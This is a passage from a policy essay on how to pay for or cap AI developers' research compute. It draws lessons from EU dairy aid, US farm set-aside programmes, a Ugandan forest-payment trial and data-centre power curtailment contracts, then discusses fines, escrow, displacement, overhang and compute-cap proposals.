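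Repayment addresses a similar trick, in which a developer limits its training compute for nine months and then catches up in the last three. The funder has then paid for a delay that no longer exists.

Some exceptions are reasonable. A developer might need to retrain a model that has started to misbehave, or close a security hole that attackers are using. But the person running a project can call almost any project urgent, so the contract should limit the total hours and let the auditor reject a claim. The developer will probably also want permission to leave if a named rival does. Granting it makes the agreement more fragile, though it should also lower the price.

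### How the EU penalised dairy farmers who fell short

The simplest penalty for a shortfall is to pay less. The EU relied on it in 2016, when milk prices had fallen to about 26 cents a kilogram after Russia banned European dairy products and the EU abolished its production quotas. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1612* (2016) offered farmers €14 for every 100 kg less milk they delivered over three months than in the same months a year earlier.

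Any farmer who had delivered cow's milk to a dairy in July 2016 could apply. The minimum cut was 1,500 kg, and the EU paid for cuts of up to half of a farmer's earlier deliveries. The €150 million budget covered 1,071,428 tonnes. Farmers applied for payment within 45 days after the three months ended, and national authorities paid only after checking the reduction. The Irish Farmers Journal reported that a Commission official told the European Parliament the checks would use the dairies' accounts. That was sensible, because farmers don't write those accounts. A cloud provider's invoices could serve the same purpose for a developer that rents its chips, but not for one that owns them.

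A farmer who delivered at least 80% of the promised cut received the full rate for whatever he had delivered. Below that, the rate fell in steps. The table applies the same steps to the example developer:

| Share of promised cut delivered | Rate paid | Farmer who promised 10,000 kg | Example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full | €1,400 | $841 million |
| 80% | Full | €1,120 | $673 million |
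| 79% | 80% of full | €885 | $532 million |
| 50% | 80% of full | €560 | $336 million |
| 49% | Half | €343 | $206 million |
| 20% | Half | €140 | $84 million |
| 19% | Nothing | €0 | $0 |

Steps this steep are a poor fit for compute. The developer would lose $141 million for slipping from 80% to 79%, a difference of 3.4 million GPU-hours. An audit error of 6% of its R&D compute would be about 81 million GPU-hours, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell 80% from 60%, and the two sides would spend the year arguing about which step applied. A sliding scale would leave them less to dispute.

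*Aid scheme for milk production reduction* (2016), the Commission's tally of applications, shows that farmers applied in the first round for aid to cut production by 1,060,021 tonnes, which took up 99% of the budget. Second-round applications exceeded the 11,407 tonnes that remained, so the Commission scaled them down and closed the scheme.

The farmers cut production by less than they had signed up for. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Exceptional support for EU milk producers in 2014–2016* (2021), the scheme paid for a reduction of 833,551 tonnes, which was 78% of what the budget covered and 1.69% of EU deliveries over the period. In Germany, 20% of the farmers withdrew before claiming any money. Milk prices had begun to recover in August, while the payment stayed at 14 cents. This probably persuaded some of them to leave, since they would lose only the aid. The EU paid only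 for the cuts that farmers made, but it had no way to hold them to their promises.

The European Court of Auditors' main criticism was that the scheme had also, very likely, paid some farmers for cuts they would have made anyway. Between June and September, before the scheme's first reduction period began, farmers delivered about a million tonnes less than in the same months of 2015, which is more than the scheme later paid for. In Finland, a quarter of applicants reduced their deliveries by more than 90% and accounted for 60% of the country's reduction, which suggests that the scheme was paying farmers who were retiring anyway.

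One Irish applicant cut his own deliveries by transferring about 200 cows to another farmer, along with a lease on the land and milking facilities, and that farmer kept delivering milk from the same cows. The Commission had recognised early on that it might pay for cuts that would have happened anyway, but it wrote no safeguards into the regulation. National schemes that ran alongside the EU one in Germany and Finland excluded farmers who were giving up milk production, and Germany also excluded those who had moved cows to another farm. A compute contract needs similar clauses to cover a company that is already winding down its frontier research and one that leases its chips to an affiliate.

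In 2019 the Commission itself concluded that, because of the timing, it could not say that the scheme had reduced production.

### How large a fine has to be

If the funder only withholds payment, a developer that abandons the whole reduction loses $2.50 per GPU-hour. It will abandon the reduction as soon as a GPU-hour of R&D becomes worth more than that. A fine can make the loss larger.

Take a developer that secretly uses an hour it has promised to give up. Let v here be what it gains from the hour, after subtracting anything the chip would have earned in permitted work. The auditor detects the breach with probability q, and the developer then repays s and pays a fine f. Breaking the contract is a bad bet if

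q(s + f) > v

which means that the fine has to satisfy

f > v/q − s

On the day of signing, deterring a breach may require no fine beyond repayment. On the profit line from the earlier examples, the developer would gain about $0.70 by using the most valuable hour it agreed to give up. With a 30% chance of detection, having to repay $2.50 would cost it $0.75 on average, which is just enough to deter it.

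If a research breakthrough raises v to $10, the fine has to exceed 10/0.3 − 2.50, or about $30.80 per GPU-hour. The table shows the minimum fine for other values. The last row uses the earlier estimate based on a 1% fall in OpenAI's value.

| Gain from an hour in breach | 30% chance of detection | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | none | none | none |
| $5 | $14.17 | $5.83 | $3.06 |
| $10 | $30.83 | $14.17 | $8.61 |
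| $42 | $137.50 | $67.50 | $44.17 |

Other things besides a breakthrough can raise v after signing. A rival may release a stronger model or drop out of its own agreement. AI systems may get better at running experiments, which makes each hour of experiments more productive. The contract itself can also raise v by letting untested ideas build up. The developer will usually know about these changes before the funder does. A breakthrough that makes R&D more valuable may also make it more dangerous, so the developer may be most tempted to break the contract when the funder most needs it to comply.

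The condition treats a 30% chance of paying $33.33 as equivalent to a certain payment of $10. Most boards would prefer the certain payment, so a somewhat smaller fine might be enough. But a chief executive who believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world economy may not care much about fines of any size.

Large fines also make honest developers less willing to sign. If the developer in the example broke its promise on all 336 million GPU-hours, the $30.83 fine would add up to $10.4 billion, about 12 times what it was paid. If an honest developer faced a 2% chance of being wrongly accused of a breach that size, its expected loss, including repayment, would be $224 million. That is more than a quarter of the payment, so it would want a higher payment to sign. The funder can reduce this risk by withholding payment when the figures are doubtful and fining only when there is proof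 that the developer hid something. But requiring proof lowers q, so the fine has to go up again.

A funder that mainly wants accurate information can set much smaller penalties than one that needs the delay. Suppose the developer can admit a shortfall and lose only the payment, as the dairy farmers could. Lying is then unattractive if q(s + f) > s, which requires a fine of just over $5.83. This deters false reports, but the developer can still walk away from the commitment whenever v exceeds $2.50. To keep the reduction at a v of $10, the funder also has to charge at least $7.50 for each shortfall the developer admits, and the fine for hiding one goes back up to $30.83.

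The funder can also try to lower v. A developer fined after training a model still has the model, so the contract could bar it for a year from selling or internally using anything it trained in breach. If this removes three-quarters of the gain, v falls from $10 to $2.50 and the minimum fine from $30.83 to $5.83. The auditor would have to trace which models benefited from the breach, which is hard when the breach consisted of small experiments but quite feasible for a big training run.

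### Deposits, escrow and exit fees

A $10 billion fine won't deter a company that can't pay it. A startup might go bankrupt instead of paying, and a larger company might fight the claim in court for years. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce a penalty in a private contract if it is far larger than the harm, so a foundation may not be able to rely on one.

Escrow avoids part of this problem. An independent agent holds the funder's payment and releases it after the audit, so nobody has to recover money from the developer. The agent can also hold the money for longer. Suppose the developer earns $841 million in each of three years but receives nothing until the end, and loses all of it if the auditor proves any breach. In the third year it has $2.5 billion at stake. With a 30% chance of detection, its expected loss is $757 million, which is enough to deter a breach of up to about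 76 million GPU-hours at $10 each. A larger breach would still be profitable, though it would also be easier to detect. The developer will also ask for a larger payment if it has to wait three years.

A deposit puts the developer's own money at risk. Utilities already require similar security from AI companies, because they worry that a customer will leave after they have built power plants to serve it. In a letter objecting to OpenAI's contract for a data centre in Georgia, the environmental group NRDC (2026) lists protections that utilities elsewhere require from large customers. Dominion, in Virginia, takes collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, reduced by up to 70% for customers with good credit, and returns a fourteenth each year. Michigan's regulator set the default collateral for another utility at half the minimum charges remaining on the contract. NRDC wants cash or irrevocable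 letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, because it trusts guarantees from a parent company less.

At Dominion's rate, a 3,200-megawatt site, the size of OpenAI's, would need $4.8 billion in collateral, or $1.4 billion with the full discount. If the example developer deposited $4.8 billion against its promise, it would risk losing about $14.27 per GPU-hour in a complete breach, on top of the $2.50. That would deter the breach for v up to about $5 if the chance of detection is 30%, and up to about $10 if it is 60%. Better audits would therefore give the funder as much deterrence as billions of dollars in extra collateral.

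But the deposit is expensive for the developer. If its investors expect a return of 15% a year and the deposited money earns 4%, tying up $4.8 billion costs $528 million a year, or 63% of what the funder pays. A letter of credit may be cheaper. The developer could also pledge its chips, which at $30,000 each are worth about $9 billion once the fleet has tripled. Seizing them would also stop the training, but lenders may already have a claim on them.

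Exit terms determine how long a contract lasts in practice. NRDC recommends that a customer who leaves early pay the minimum bill for every remaining month. It notes that one utility lets customers reduce their capacity by 20% in the eighth year if they give 42 months' notice. An AI developer is unlikely to accept 42 months' notice, and its compute could grow almost fiftyfold in that time if it kept tripling every year. Six months seems more realistic, and would give the funder time to renegotiate and rivals time to decide whether to leave too.

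Weak exit terms can let a company escape its commitment. Peter Hubbard, one of Georgia's utility commissioners, complained that loopholes in the state's rules for data centres let a company make only four years of payments on a 15-year contract, according to The Current GA (2026). NRDC writes that Meta sold 80% of its stake in a Louisiana data centre on the day it won approval for the power plants to supply the site, and that Meta could now leave after as little as four years. A compute contract should therefore bind the parent company and whoever buys the chips.

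Georgia Power, Georgia's main electricity company, promised in a joint statement not to charge households and small businesses for revenue it loses when a data centre ends its contract early (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). This protects those customers but gives the data centre no reason to stay.

### Contracts that already switch computers off

Some companies are already paid to stop computing for a while. Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Texas, buys electricity under long-term contracts and can sell it back to the grid at the current market price (Riot Platforms, *Riot Produces 333 Bitcoin While Realizing Expanded Benefits of Power Strategy*, 2023). When a heatwave pushed prices up in August 2023, Riot cut its power use by more than 95% at times of peak demand (The Block, *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August*, 2023).

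Riot made far more money from power credits in August 2023 than from mining. *Riot Platforms Report August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) lists $24.2 million in credits for power Riot sold back to the grid when electricity was scarce, and another $7.4 million from the grid operator's demand response programmes, which reward customers for being able to cut their use when supplies are tight. Riot sold 300 bitcoin that month for $8.6 million. It mined 333, down from 410 in July, a drop worth only about $2.2 million.

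Nobody had to estimate a baseline for the power credits, because Riot had already bought the electricity and the amount it could sell back was written in its contract. A compute funder could similarly buy back chip-hours that a developer has already booked with a cloud provider, and leave the chips idle. The funder then wouldn't have to forecast the developer's use of those chips, as long as the developer couldn't book others instead.

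The two kinds of credit also show the difference between paying for delivery and paying for availability. Riot earned the power credits by giving up electricity, whereas grid programmes often pay customers for standing ready, whether or not the operator calls on them.

OpenAI's agreement in Georgia is mainly about the availability of electricity. Georgia Power will supply about 3,200 megawatts to a planned campus near Savannah for 25 years, and may reduce the supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand on the grid is high (Georgia Power, 2026). OpenAI pays the full cost of the infrastructure and provides financial guarantees. In return, it gets electricity for a $20 billion project, delivered in phases from 2028 to 2032. Accepting such reductions may also help data centres connect to the grid sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy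 demand*. Georgia Power gets a large customer and can build fewer power plants for future growth.

The public cannot see whether OpenAI is also paid for the flexibility, or what it owes if it fails to cut its power use. Haswell (2026), in *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, told the regulator that Georgia Power was filing the whole contract as a trade secret. The best-known agreement to curtail an AI data centre is therefore nearly useless as a model for penalties.

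Neither contract needs to reduce the computing done in a year by much. Canary Media points out that demand for electricity peaks for only a few hours a year. If Georgia Power cut the full 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours, the site would lose 0.36% of its yearly electricity, assuming it otherwise ran at full power. Reducing the yearly total by 20% would require the same cut for about 5,600 hours, or 64% of the year.

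Even the 0.36% may be too high, because the computing can continue on other power or be done later. NetNewsLedger reports that OpenAI's future sites could use batteries and their own generators to draw less from the grid without stopping any chips. Google has agreements with two American utilities to reduce the power its machine-learning work uses when the grid is strained. The agreements build on its earlier practice of moving non-urgent jobs to another time, according to TechNewsWorld's *Google Grid Deal Helps Sate AI Energy Gluttony*. Pausing a training run for three hours delays it but does not reduce the total computing.

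A compute funder could still pay for availability, with an annual retainer that gives it the right to demand a reduction when it wants one, for example after a serious accident, rather than buying one every year. Suppose the retainer is $84 million a year and the funder also pays the usual $841 million in any year it demands the cut. If it does so in one year out of five, the average cost is $252 million a year. In the other four years the developer trains as much as it likes, so this only suits a funder that expects some warning before AI becomes dangerous.

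It would also need strong penalties. The funder would probably demand the cut after a breakthrough or an accident, and the developer would have the most to gain by refusing after a breakthrough. Regular drills would at least show that the developer can stop quickly. If the funder paid $2.50 for each GPU-hour lost, halting all of the example developer's R&D for a day would cost the funder about $12 million.

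## Testing whether a reduction was real or moved elsewhere

Suppose the example developer keeps its promise. It uses 1,346 million GPU-hours for R&D, the auditor confirms the number, and the funder pays $841 million for a credited reduction of 336 million. Across the whole industry, R&D compute may still have fallen by much less than that, or not at all. To find out, an evaluator has to work out

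net reduction = credited reduction − what would have happened anyway − displacement

What would have happened anyway covers cuts the developer had already planned, as well as any padding in the baseline. Displacement is activity that stops in one place and starts in another because of the programme. A cut that was coming anyway causes no extra displacement, so the evaluator applies the displaced share only to the rest. If h is the share of the credited reduction that would have happened anyway, d the displaced share of the remainder, and s the price per credited hour, the funder really pays

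s / [(1 − h)(1 − d)]

for each hour avoided. Say a quarter of the developer's cut would have happened anyway, which is 84 million GPU-hours, and a third of the remaining 252 million moves elsewhere, which is another 84 million. The net reduction is then 168 million GPU-hours, and each one has cost the funder $5 instead of $2.50. Those shares are made up, and others give very different prices:

| Would have happened anyway | Displaced share of the rest | Net reduction (million GPU-hours) | Cost per GPU-hour avoided |
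|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 336 | $2.50 |
| 8% | 20% | 248 | $3.40 |
| 25% | 33% | 168 | $5.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 84 | $10.00 |
| 50% | 80% | 34 | $25.00 |
| Any share | 100% | 0 | No reduction at any price |

The 8% and 20% are estimates from an American farmland programme, and researchers dispute the 20%.

### Cuts that would have happened anyway

Some of the best evidence on paying people not to do something comes from a randomised trial in western Uganda, where a conservation charity offered forest owners about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017, *Cash for carbon*). Public lotteries assigned 60 of 121 villages to receive the offer for two years. In satellite images sharp enough to show single trees, tree cover fell by 9.1% in the villages without the offer and by 4.2% in the villages with it.

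Only 32% of eligible owners enrolled, so the result depended heavily on which owners they were. The researchers identified which kinds of owner cleared the most trees in the unpaid villages, and used this to predict how much each owner in the paid villages would have cleared without the offer. This predicted clearing was unrelated to whether an owner enrolled. If the 32% had been the owners who would have cleared least, the charity would have paid for the same amount of conservation without saving any trees.

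A compute programme is unlikely to repeat the Ugandan result. Most owners in Uganda who stayed out said they didn't know about the programme or what it was for, so enrolment depended partly on who had heard of it. Every leading AI developer would hear of an $841 million offer and would compare it with its own plans before signing.

An auction can still pay for reductions that would have happened anyway. Aspelund and Russo, who study the US Conservation Reserve Program, point out that market mechanisms select landowners by their costs, not by whether the payment changes what they do. A farmer who was about to give up a field anyway loses nothing by retiring it and can bid very low. A developer that already planned to train less that year can do the same.

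The Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive land out of production for 10 to 15 years. In early 2005 it covered 34.8 million acres and cost about $1.7 billion a year. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Resources and Environmental Indicators, 2006 Edition* cites an estimate that about 8% of the land might have left production even without the programme.

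Evidence from land that the programme rejected suggests that the share that would have been retired anyway is higher than 8%. In 2016 the programme rejected about 82% of offers, compared with less than half in other years. Amber Waves' *What happened to land rejected from the Conservation Reserve Program?* notes that many of these offers would probably have succeeded in another year, which makes the rejected land a reasonable comparison group. Rosenberg, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *Land use of rejected, enrolled, and expiring fields*, found that 37.7% of the rejected acres were in crops over the next three years and 15.7% had entered the programme by another route. More than half of the land that stayed out of the programme was therefore not in crops. Some of it was forage, which is still farming, so the share that would have been retired anyway is lower than that, but it could easily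 be several times 8%.

Rejected developers would make a much worse comparison group than rejected farmers, because they would react to what the paid ones do.

### Where the compute can go

A reduction moves elsewhere most directly when another developer uses the same chips. The 336 million GPU-hours equal about 38,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. If the example developer rents those chips to a rival that also devotes 64% of its compute to R&D, the rival will use 215 million of those GPU-hours for R&D. Even if the contract forbids renting to AI companies, the extra chips on the market lower rents, so other developers can afford more compute. Customers may also switch to a rival whose models are improving faster, and the rival can spend the added revenue on research.

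A developer can also move training compute to outside suppliers. AI Futures Project describes a developer that has another company generate synthetic data or run a model through practice tasks, then buys the graded results for its own training. The developer stays within its limit because that computation runs on the other company's chips. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Calero adds that a company could split itself into several legal entities, each with its own limit, so the authority has to add up the compute of related entities.

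Farm programmes show how large displacement can get when much of an industry stays outside. In 1983 the US government held huge stocks of surplus crops, and its payment-in-kind programme offered farmers some of them in return for growing less corn, sorghum, wheat, rice and cotton. *Production Controls & Set Aside Acreage Discussion, Part IV* (Coppess, Schnitkey and Zulauf, 2020) reports that the programme took 49.2 million acres out of production, on top of the 26.8 million that farmers idled under other programmes. GAO's *Department of Agriculture's Acquisition and Distribution of Commodities* (1984) reports that the government didn't have enough of four of the crops to pay everyone and had to buy more from farmers.

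Harvests shrank by less than the idled land would suggest. Ericksen and Collins, in *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs*, compared the two and called the difference slippage:

| Crop and year | Change in idled land (million acres) | Change in harvested land (million acres) | Harvest change as a share of idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1982 | +2.1 | −1.8 | 86% |
| Corn, 1983 | +30.1 | −21.2 | 70% |
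| Wheat, 1982 | +5.8 | −2.7 | 47% |
| Wheat, 1983 | +24.2 | −16.5 | 68% |

The 1983 programme cost $9.8 to $10.9 billion, or $200 to $220 for each extra acre idled. If 70% is about right for all five crops, the government paid around $300 for each acre actually removed from the harvest.

Farmers outside the programmes caused much of the slippage. They expected the cuts to raise crop prices, so they planted more. In 1982, farmers with 78% of the land in the corn programme's records signed up, but only those with 29% followed through. The rest could drop out without penalty. Farmers who didn't take part planted 9% more corn than their usual acreage. Farmers have good reason to drop out when they see their neighbours enrol, and so do AI developers when they see their rivals sign up to slow down.

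Farmers also idled their worst land first. A developer would likewise cut its least useful experiments first, so a 20% cut in GPU-hours would probably reduce its research progress by less than 20%.

Stocks of the five crops fell by 62.4% in total, of which government auditors attributed 35.5 percentage points to the programme and 26.9 to a summer drought. Simply comparing stocks before and after would have overstated the programme's effect by about three-quarters. A chip shortage could likewise make a compute programme look more effective than it was.

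### A dispute over slippage

The Conservation Reserve Program led to a long debate about whether retiring cropland moves farming to other land. Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that for every 100 acres farmers retired in the central United States, they brought 20 acres of other land into crops. This could happen because crop prices rise or because farmers replace the land they retired. The new cropland cancelled 9% of the reduction in water erosion and 14% of the reduction in wind erosion, so each new acre caused about half to two-thirds as much erosion as retiring an acre had prevented. Similarly, an hour of R&D that moves from the leading developer to one a year behind offsets less of the benefit than an hour that moves to the leader's closest rival, and an evaluator could give it less weight.

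Bucholtz and Roberts (2002), in *Slippage or Spurious Correlation*, thought Wu had mistaken a coincidence for an effect. Farmers mostly retire poor land, and poor land often moves in and out of farming. Areas with a lot of poor land will therefore have many retired acres and many newly ploughed ones, even if neither causes the other. When the pair followed changes over time instead of comparing places, they found little or no new planting of commodity crops, though some pasture had become hay fields. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in their comment *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, replicated Wu's results, corrected for the problem and found no convincing evidence of slippage. Wu (2005), in a reply with the same title as the original article, answered that their central objection fitted neither the programme's rules nor its data.

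Later studies still found some slippage. Fleming (2010) used satellite images of 1,053 counties in the Midwest and northern Plains and found less than Wu had. Uchida (2011), in *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, studied individual farms and found that the average farmer who enrolled only part of a farm turned 25% of its uncultivated land into cropland as a result. This is a reason for a compute programme to enrol whole companies rather than single laboratories or data centres.

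Roberts and Bucholtz also argued, more importantly for AI, that Wu's data couldn't measure slippage caused by crop prices. A higher national price reaches farmers everywhere, so comparing one region with another won't reveal its effect. Chips also trade on a world market. If a payment to one developer makes chips slightly cheaper for all the others, comparing those developers with each other won't reveal the effect, so the evaluator has to look at total R&D compute across the industry.

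The Uganda researchers tested for displacement in several ways. They measured tree cover across whole villages, so they would have noticed if owners had protected their enrolled forest and cut trees elsewhere in the village. They checked whether the programme seemed more effective near government forest reserves, where owners could have taken trees illegally, and whether unpaid villages lost more trees if they were close to paid ones. They also asked owners whether timber dealers had started visiting unpaid villages more often. None of these tests found displacement. The researchers still reduced their estimate of the benefit by 10% in case they had missed some nearby, and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out more clearing elsewhere in the country.

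That reassuring result depends on the programme's size. Sixty villages supply a tiny part of Uganda's timber and charcoal, so paying them hardly affects the national price, but the researchers expected that a larger programme might affect it. A programme that paid the leading AI developers would be large from the start. But an evaluator would have only a few companies to watch, and they can't add much compute quickly unless somebody sells or rents them chips. A funder that signs up all of them and controls where the freed chips go should therefore see less displacement than the farm programmes did.

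### Rivals in other countries

A funder in Washington can't sign up every developer in the world, and better algorithms could help a rival that hasn't signed up to catch up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates this kind of catch-up with a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stops completely, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halving time of four months would halve those periods. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because less compute would be available for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed up progress again.

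He also thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could give authoritarian states an advantage, perhaps a permanent one.

AI Futures Project estimated in the summer that China was four to eight months behind the United States. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. This implies that Chinese developers working alone would advance at a third to two-thirds of their usual pace.

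A 20% cut is far short of a halt. If all the leading American developers made such a cut and fell 40 days behind schedule, their lead over China would shrink by roughly two to four weeks on those figures, so it would take several such cuts to use up the lead.

AI Futures Project also argues that American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state. If the companies race ahead, China may steal the results almost immediately, so slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead. That is plausible if the companies improve their security, but a contract that pays for unused GPU-hours doesn't require them to.

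Displacement can also be negative, meaning that a reduction in one place leads to reductions elsewhere. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries, each of which believes that human extinction has a 50% chance if it rushes to build AI smarter than people, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. Each would want to rush if the other did and hold back otherwise, so a payment that visibly slowed one might also slow the other. Carlsmith warns that this mutual restraint fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

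### What the money does next

A developer paid to do less R&D has spare chips and extra money. If the example developer rents out the 336 million GPU-hours it gave up at the index price of $2.74 an hour, it earns $922 million on top of the funder's $841 million. The total would buy about 59,000 more H100s at $30,000 each. Using those chips for R&D 64% of the time would give the developer 329 million GPU-hours a year, almost as many as it gave up.

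That is the worst case, since buildings and electricity would take much of the money, and investors might have paid for the chips anyway. But it is still fairly clear that paying a developer adds to its later training. Calero describes a loop in which revenue brings investment, investment pays for R&D, and better models bring more revenue, and he notes that a tax on serving customers slows this loop. A payment speeds it up, so a one-year contract may shrink the training budget this year and enlarge it the next. A limit lasting several years prevents this, as long as it doesn't rise with the number of chips the developer owns.

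The payment can also draw new developers into the industry. The example developer receives $841 million in payments and loses $117 million in profit by taking part, so the programme is worth $724 million a year to it. If four such developers each cut their R&D by 20%, and the payments attract a fifth developer that does as much R&D as each of the others does after the cut, total R&D returns to its original level.

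Corn farmers may have responded this way in 1978. They idled 6.1 million acres under a government programme, yet harvested 0.3 million more acres nationwide than the year before. The government calculated one of the payments at 20 cents a bushel on land that farmers planted, and Ericksen and Collins think this attractive rate may have encouraged planting. This is weak evidence that new farmers entered, since existing farmers could have done all the extra planting, but it does show that an industry grew while the government was paying it to cut back.

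In AI, the payment is more likely to keep a struggling developer going than to create a new one. A fleet as large as the example developer's will be next year would cost about $9 billion in chips alone, and few investors would spend that to collect $724 million a year. But a company that already has the chips and is thinking of leaving frontier research has a reason to stay, because it would be paid only if it did. The funder can limit both effects by restricting the offer to companies that were training large models before the announcement, and by continuing to pay a company that leaves until its contract ends, provided it doesn't sell its research operation to someone who will continue the research.

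### Overhang and the trouble with short pauses

R&D can also move to a later year. A developer can generate training data before the limit starts, keep improving its algorithms while the limit applies, and have more and better chips ready when it ends.

Whether the reduction measured in the Uganda trial was worth its cost depends on what owners did after the payments stopped. The researchers had no data from that period, so they considered three possibilities. In their main scenario, owners cleared trees 50% faster than normal until they had caught up on the clearing they had put off, and the programme's benefits were 2.4 times its costs. If owners caught up at once, the benefits fell to 0.8 times the costs, and if they went back to their normal pace, the benefits rose to 14.8 times the costs. Jacobson (2013) similarly notes that effects after a land conservation contract ends can make its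 measured benefits too high or too low.

The 1983 programme and the government's other farm programmes together cut American production of the five crops by about 18%, according to GAO's *1983 Payment-in-Kind Program Overview* (1985), but farmers caught up quickly. In 1984 they harvested 20 million more acres of corn than the year before. By 1986 corn production was near its record, and prices had collapsed. Similar payments in the 1960s kept land out of corn for years, but yields rose so fast that production generally grew anyway. Better algorithms could offset a limit on compute in the same way.

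Calero argues against short pauses by pointing to a "critical window", the period when AI is advanced enough for people to study its dangers properly and prepare for them, but not yet advanced enough to cause a disaster. He considers time inside this window much more valuable than time before it. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays it. The pause may also shorten the window, because an overhang of better chips and algorithms builds up in the meantime.

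The example developer's growth rates show the difference. Its compute triples each year and its algorithms improve 2.5-fold, so its effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Suppose the critical window covers exactly that much growth, and that the supply of chips keeps tripling whatever the developer does:

| Policy | Months inside the window | How far compute could jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | No jump |
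| Six-month pause before the window, then normal growth | 12 | 1.7-fold |
| Six-month pause before the window, then growth at double speed until the developer has caught up | 6 | No jump |
| Compute grows 50% a year inside the window | 18 | 2.9-fold |
| Compute stays flat inside the window | 26 | 11-fold |

Calero doesn't expect developers to catch up completely, so halving the time is an extreme case. He would start the slowdown before the window opens and continue it until further preparation brings little benefit.

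The jump in the last column is also a problem while the restriction lasts. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to train a model beyond the limit, and those that could already do so have more to gain by cheating. AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, which could last for years and leave so much compute unused that AI would advance extremely fast if they collapsed.

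Calero offers several replies to his own argument. A restriction lasting about five years would reduce demand for chips, which would slow chipmakers' progress because they learn by producing in large volumes. A limit that rises gradually, or a tax that developers become more willing to pay as their research gets more productive, would let them do some of their scaling during the restriction instead of all at once afterwards. He also suggests that compute is so scarce that demand may never fall below supply, so less of it would accumulate unused.

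The gradual limit is the most convincing of these. The other two conflict, because chipmakers have no reason to slow down if customers want every chip that developers take off R&D. Those chips also remain available for training, since a developer willing to turn customers away can move them back to R&D within days when the restriction ends.

A pause may still be the right choice in some circumstances, Calero writes, for example if AI becomes dangerous suddenly and without warning signs.

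A weakness of the example developer's contract, not shown in the table, is that repeating the 20% cut every year doesn't add to the delay. Using 20% less than a rising forecast each year just keeps the developer about 40 days behind. If the cut is already in place when the window opens, the developer passes through the window as fast as it would have without the cut. To fall another 40 days behind each year, it has to use 20% less than forecast in the first year, 36% less in the second and 49% less in the third. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, with a forecast that triples each year, the payment rises from $841 million to $4.5 billion and then to $18.5 billion.

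## Designing a cap on compute

A government that doesn't want to pay $18.5 billion in the third year could forbid the extra compute instead. It would first have to decide whether limiting the quantity of compute suits the danger better than putting a price on it.

### When a limit works better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between a tax and a cap in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a regulator misjudges what R&D is worth to developers, a tax leads to a different amount of compute than intended, while a cap leads to a different cost than expected. The better instrument is the one under which the regulator's error does less damage.

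The $1 tax should bring the example developer down to 1,200 million GPU-hours. But an hour of R&D could turn out to be worth 50 cents more or 50 cents less to the developer than the regulator expected, with equal probability. Under the tax, the developer uses 1,441 million GPU-hours in the first case and 959 million in the second. Under a cap of 1,200 million, it uses 1,200 million in both.

If every hour of R&D does $1 of harm, however many hours there are, the tax leads to the right amount of R&D in both cases, because the developer continues only while an hour is worth more than the harm it does. The cap costs society about $60 million more on average, since it sometimes blocks useful research and sometimes allows research that isn't worth the harm. If the harm from an extra hour instead rises steeply, from $1 at 1,200 million hours to $3 at 1,682 million, the 241 million extra hours under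 the tax do so much harm that the cap costs society $60 million less than the tax.

In general, let c be how fast the value of an hour falls as the developer uses more, b how fast the harm from an extra hour rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the developer's costs. When both lines are straight, the advantage of a price over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

A sudden jump in harm makes b very large and favours a cap. Uncertain compliance costs favour a tax or payment as long as the harm rises gently. More uncertainty makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which instrument is better.

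Calero reasons the same way. He would use caps against catastrophes, which either happen or don't, and taxes against harms that grow gradually, such as unemployment. A tax also lets the most valuable work continue, but he notes that the companies willing to pay the most may be those using AI to speed up AI research, which could be the most dangerous use.

A tax can have the same effect as a cap even when nobody knows where the jump in harm is. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and is equally likely to start anywhere between 1,000 and 3,000 million GPU-hours, each extra million hours in that range adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. Expected harm then rises smoothly, which seems to favour a tax over a cap. But the right tax in that range is $500 per GPU-hour, and no hour of R&D is worth more than $3.49 on the example developer's profit line. The developer would therefore stop at 1,000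 million hours, as it would under a cap.

A cap also works better than a fixed tax after a dangerous breakthrough that makes R&D more profitable, because a developer paying the tax would respond by doing more R&D.

### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals for AI choose a quantity, but they disagree on which one. In his World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph suggests tradable permits for developers.

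| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Who enforces it | Effect its authors expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calero | Each company's R&D compute per year, and single training runs | No figure | A central body | Slower algorithmic progress |
| AI Futures Project, August | Compute not used for customers or published safety research | 5% of a company's compute | US government, through auditors | More time for safety work while AI automates research |
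| Dean and Larsen, November | Compute used for capabilities work | 15% of a company's compute | Companies and outside auditors at first, possibly the law later | A one-year delay to an intelligence explosion |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | FLOP in any training run, and unmonitored chips | 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents | A coalition led by the US and China | Superintelligence postponed, possibly for decades |
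| Christoph | Compute in all high-stakes runs, weighted by risk | No figure | A regulator, through random audits | More spending on safety, because it reduces the permits a developer needs |
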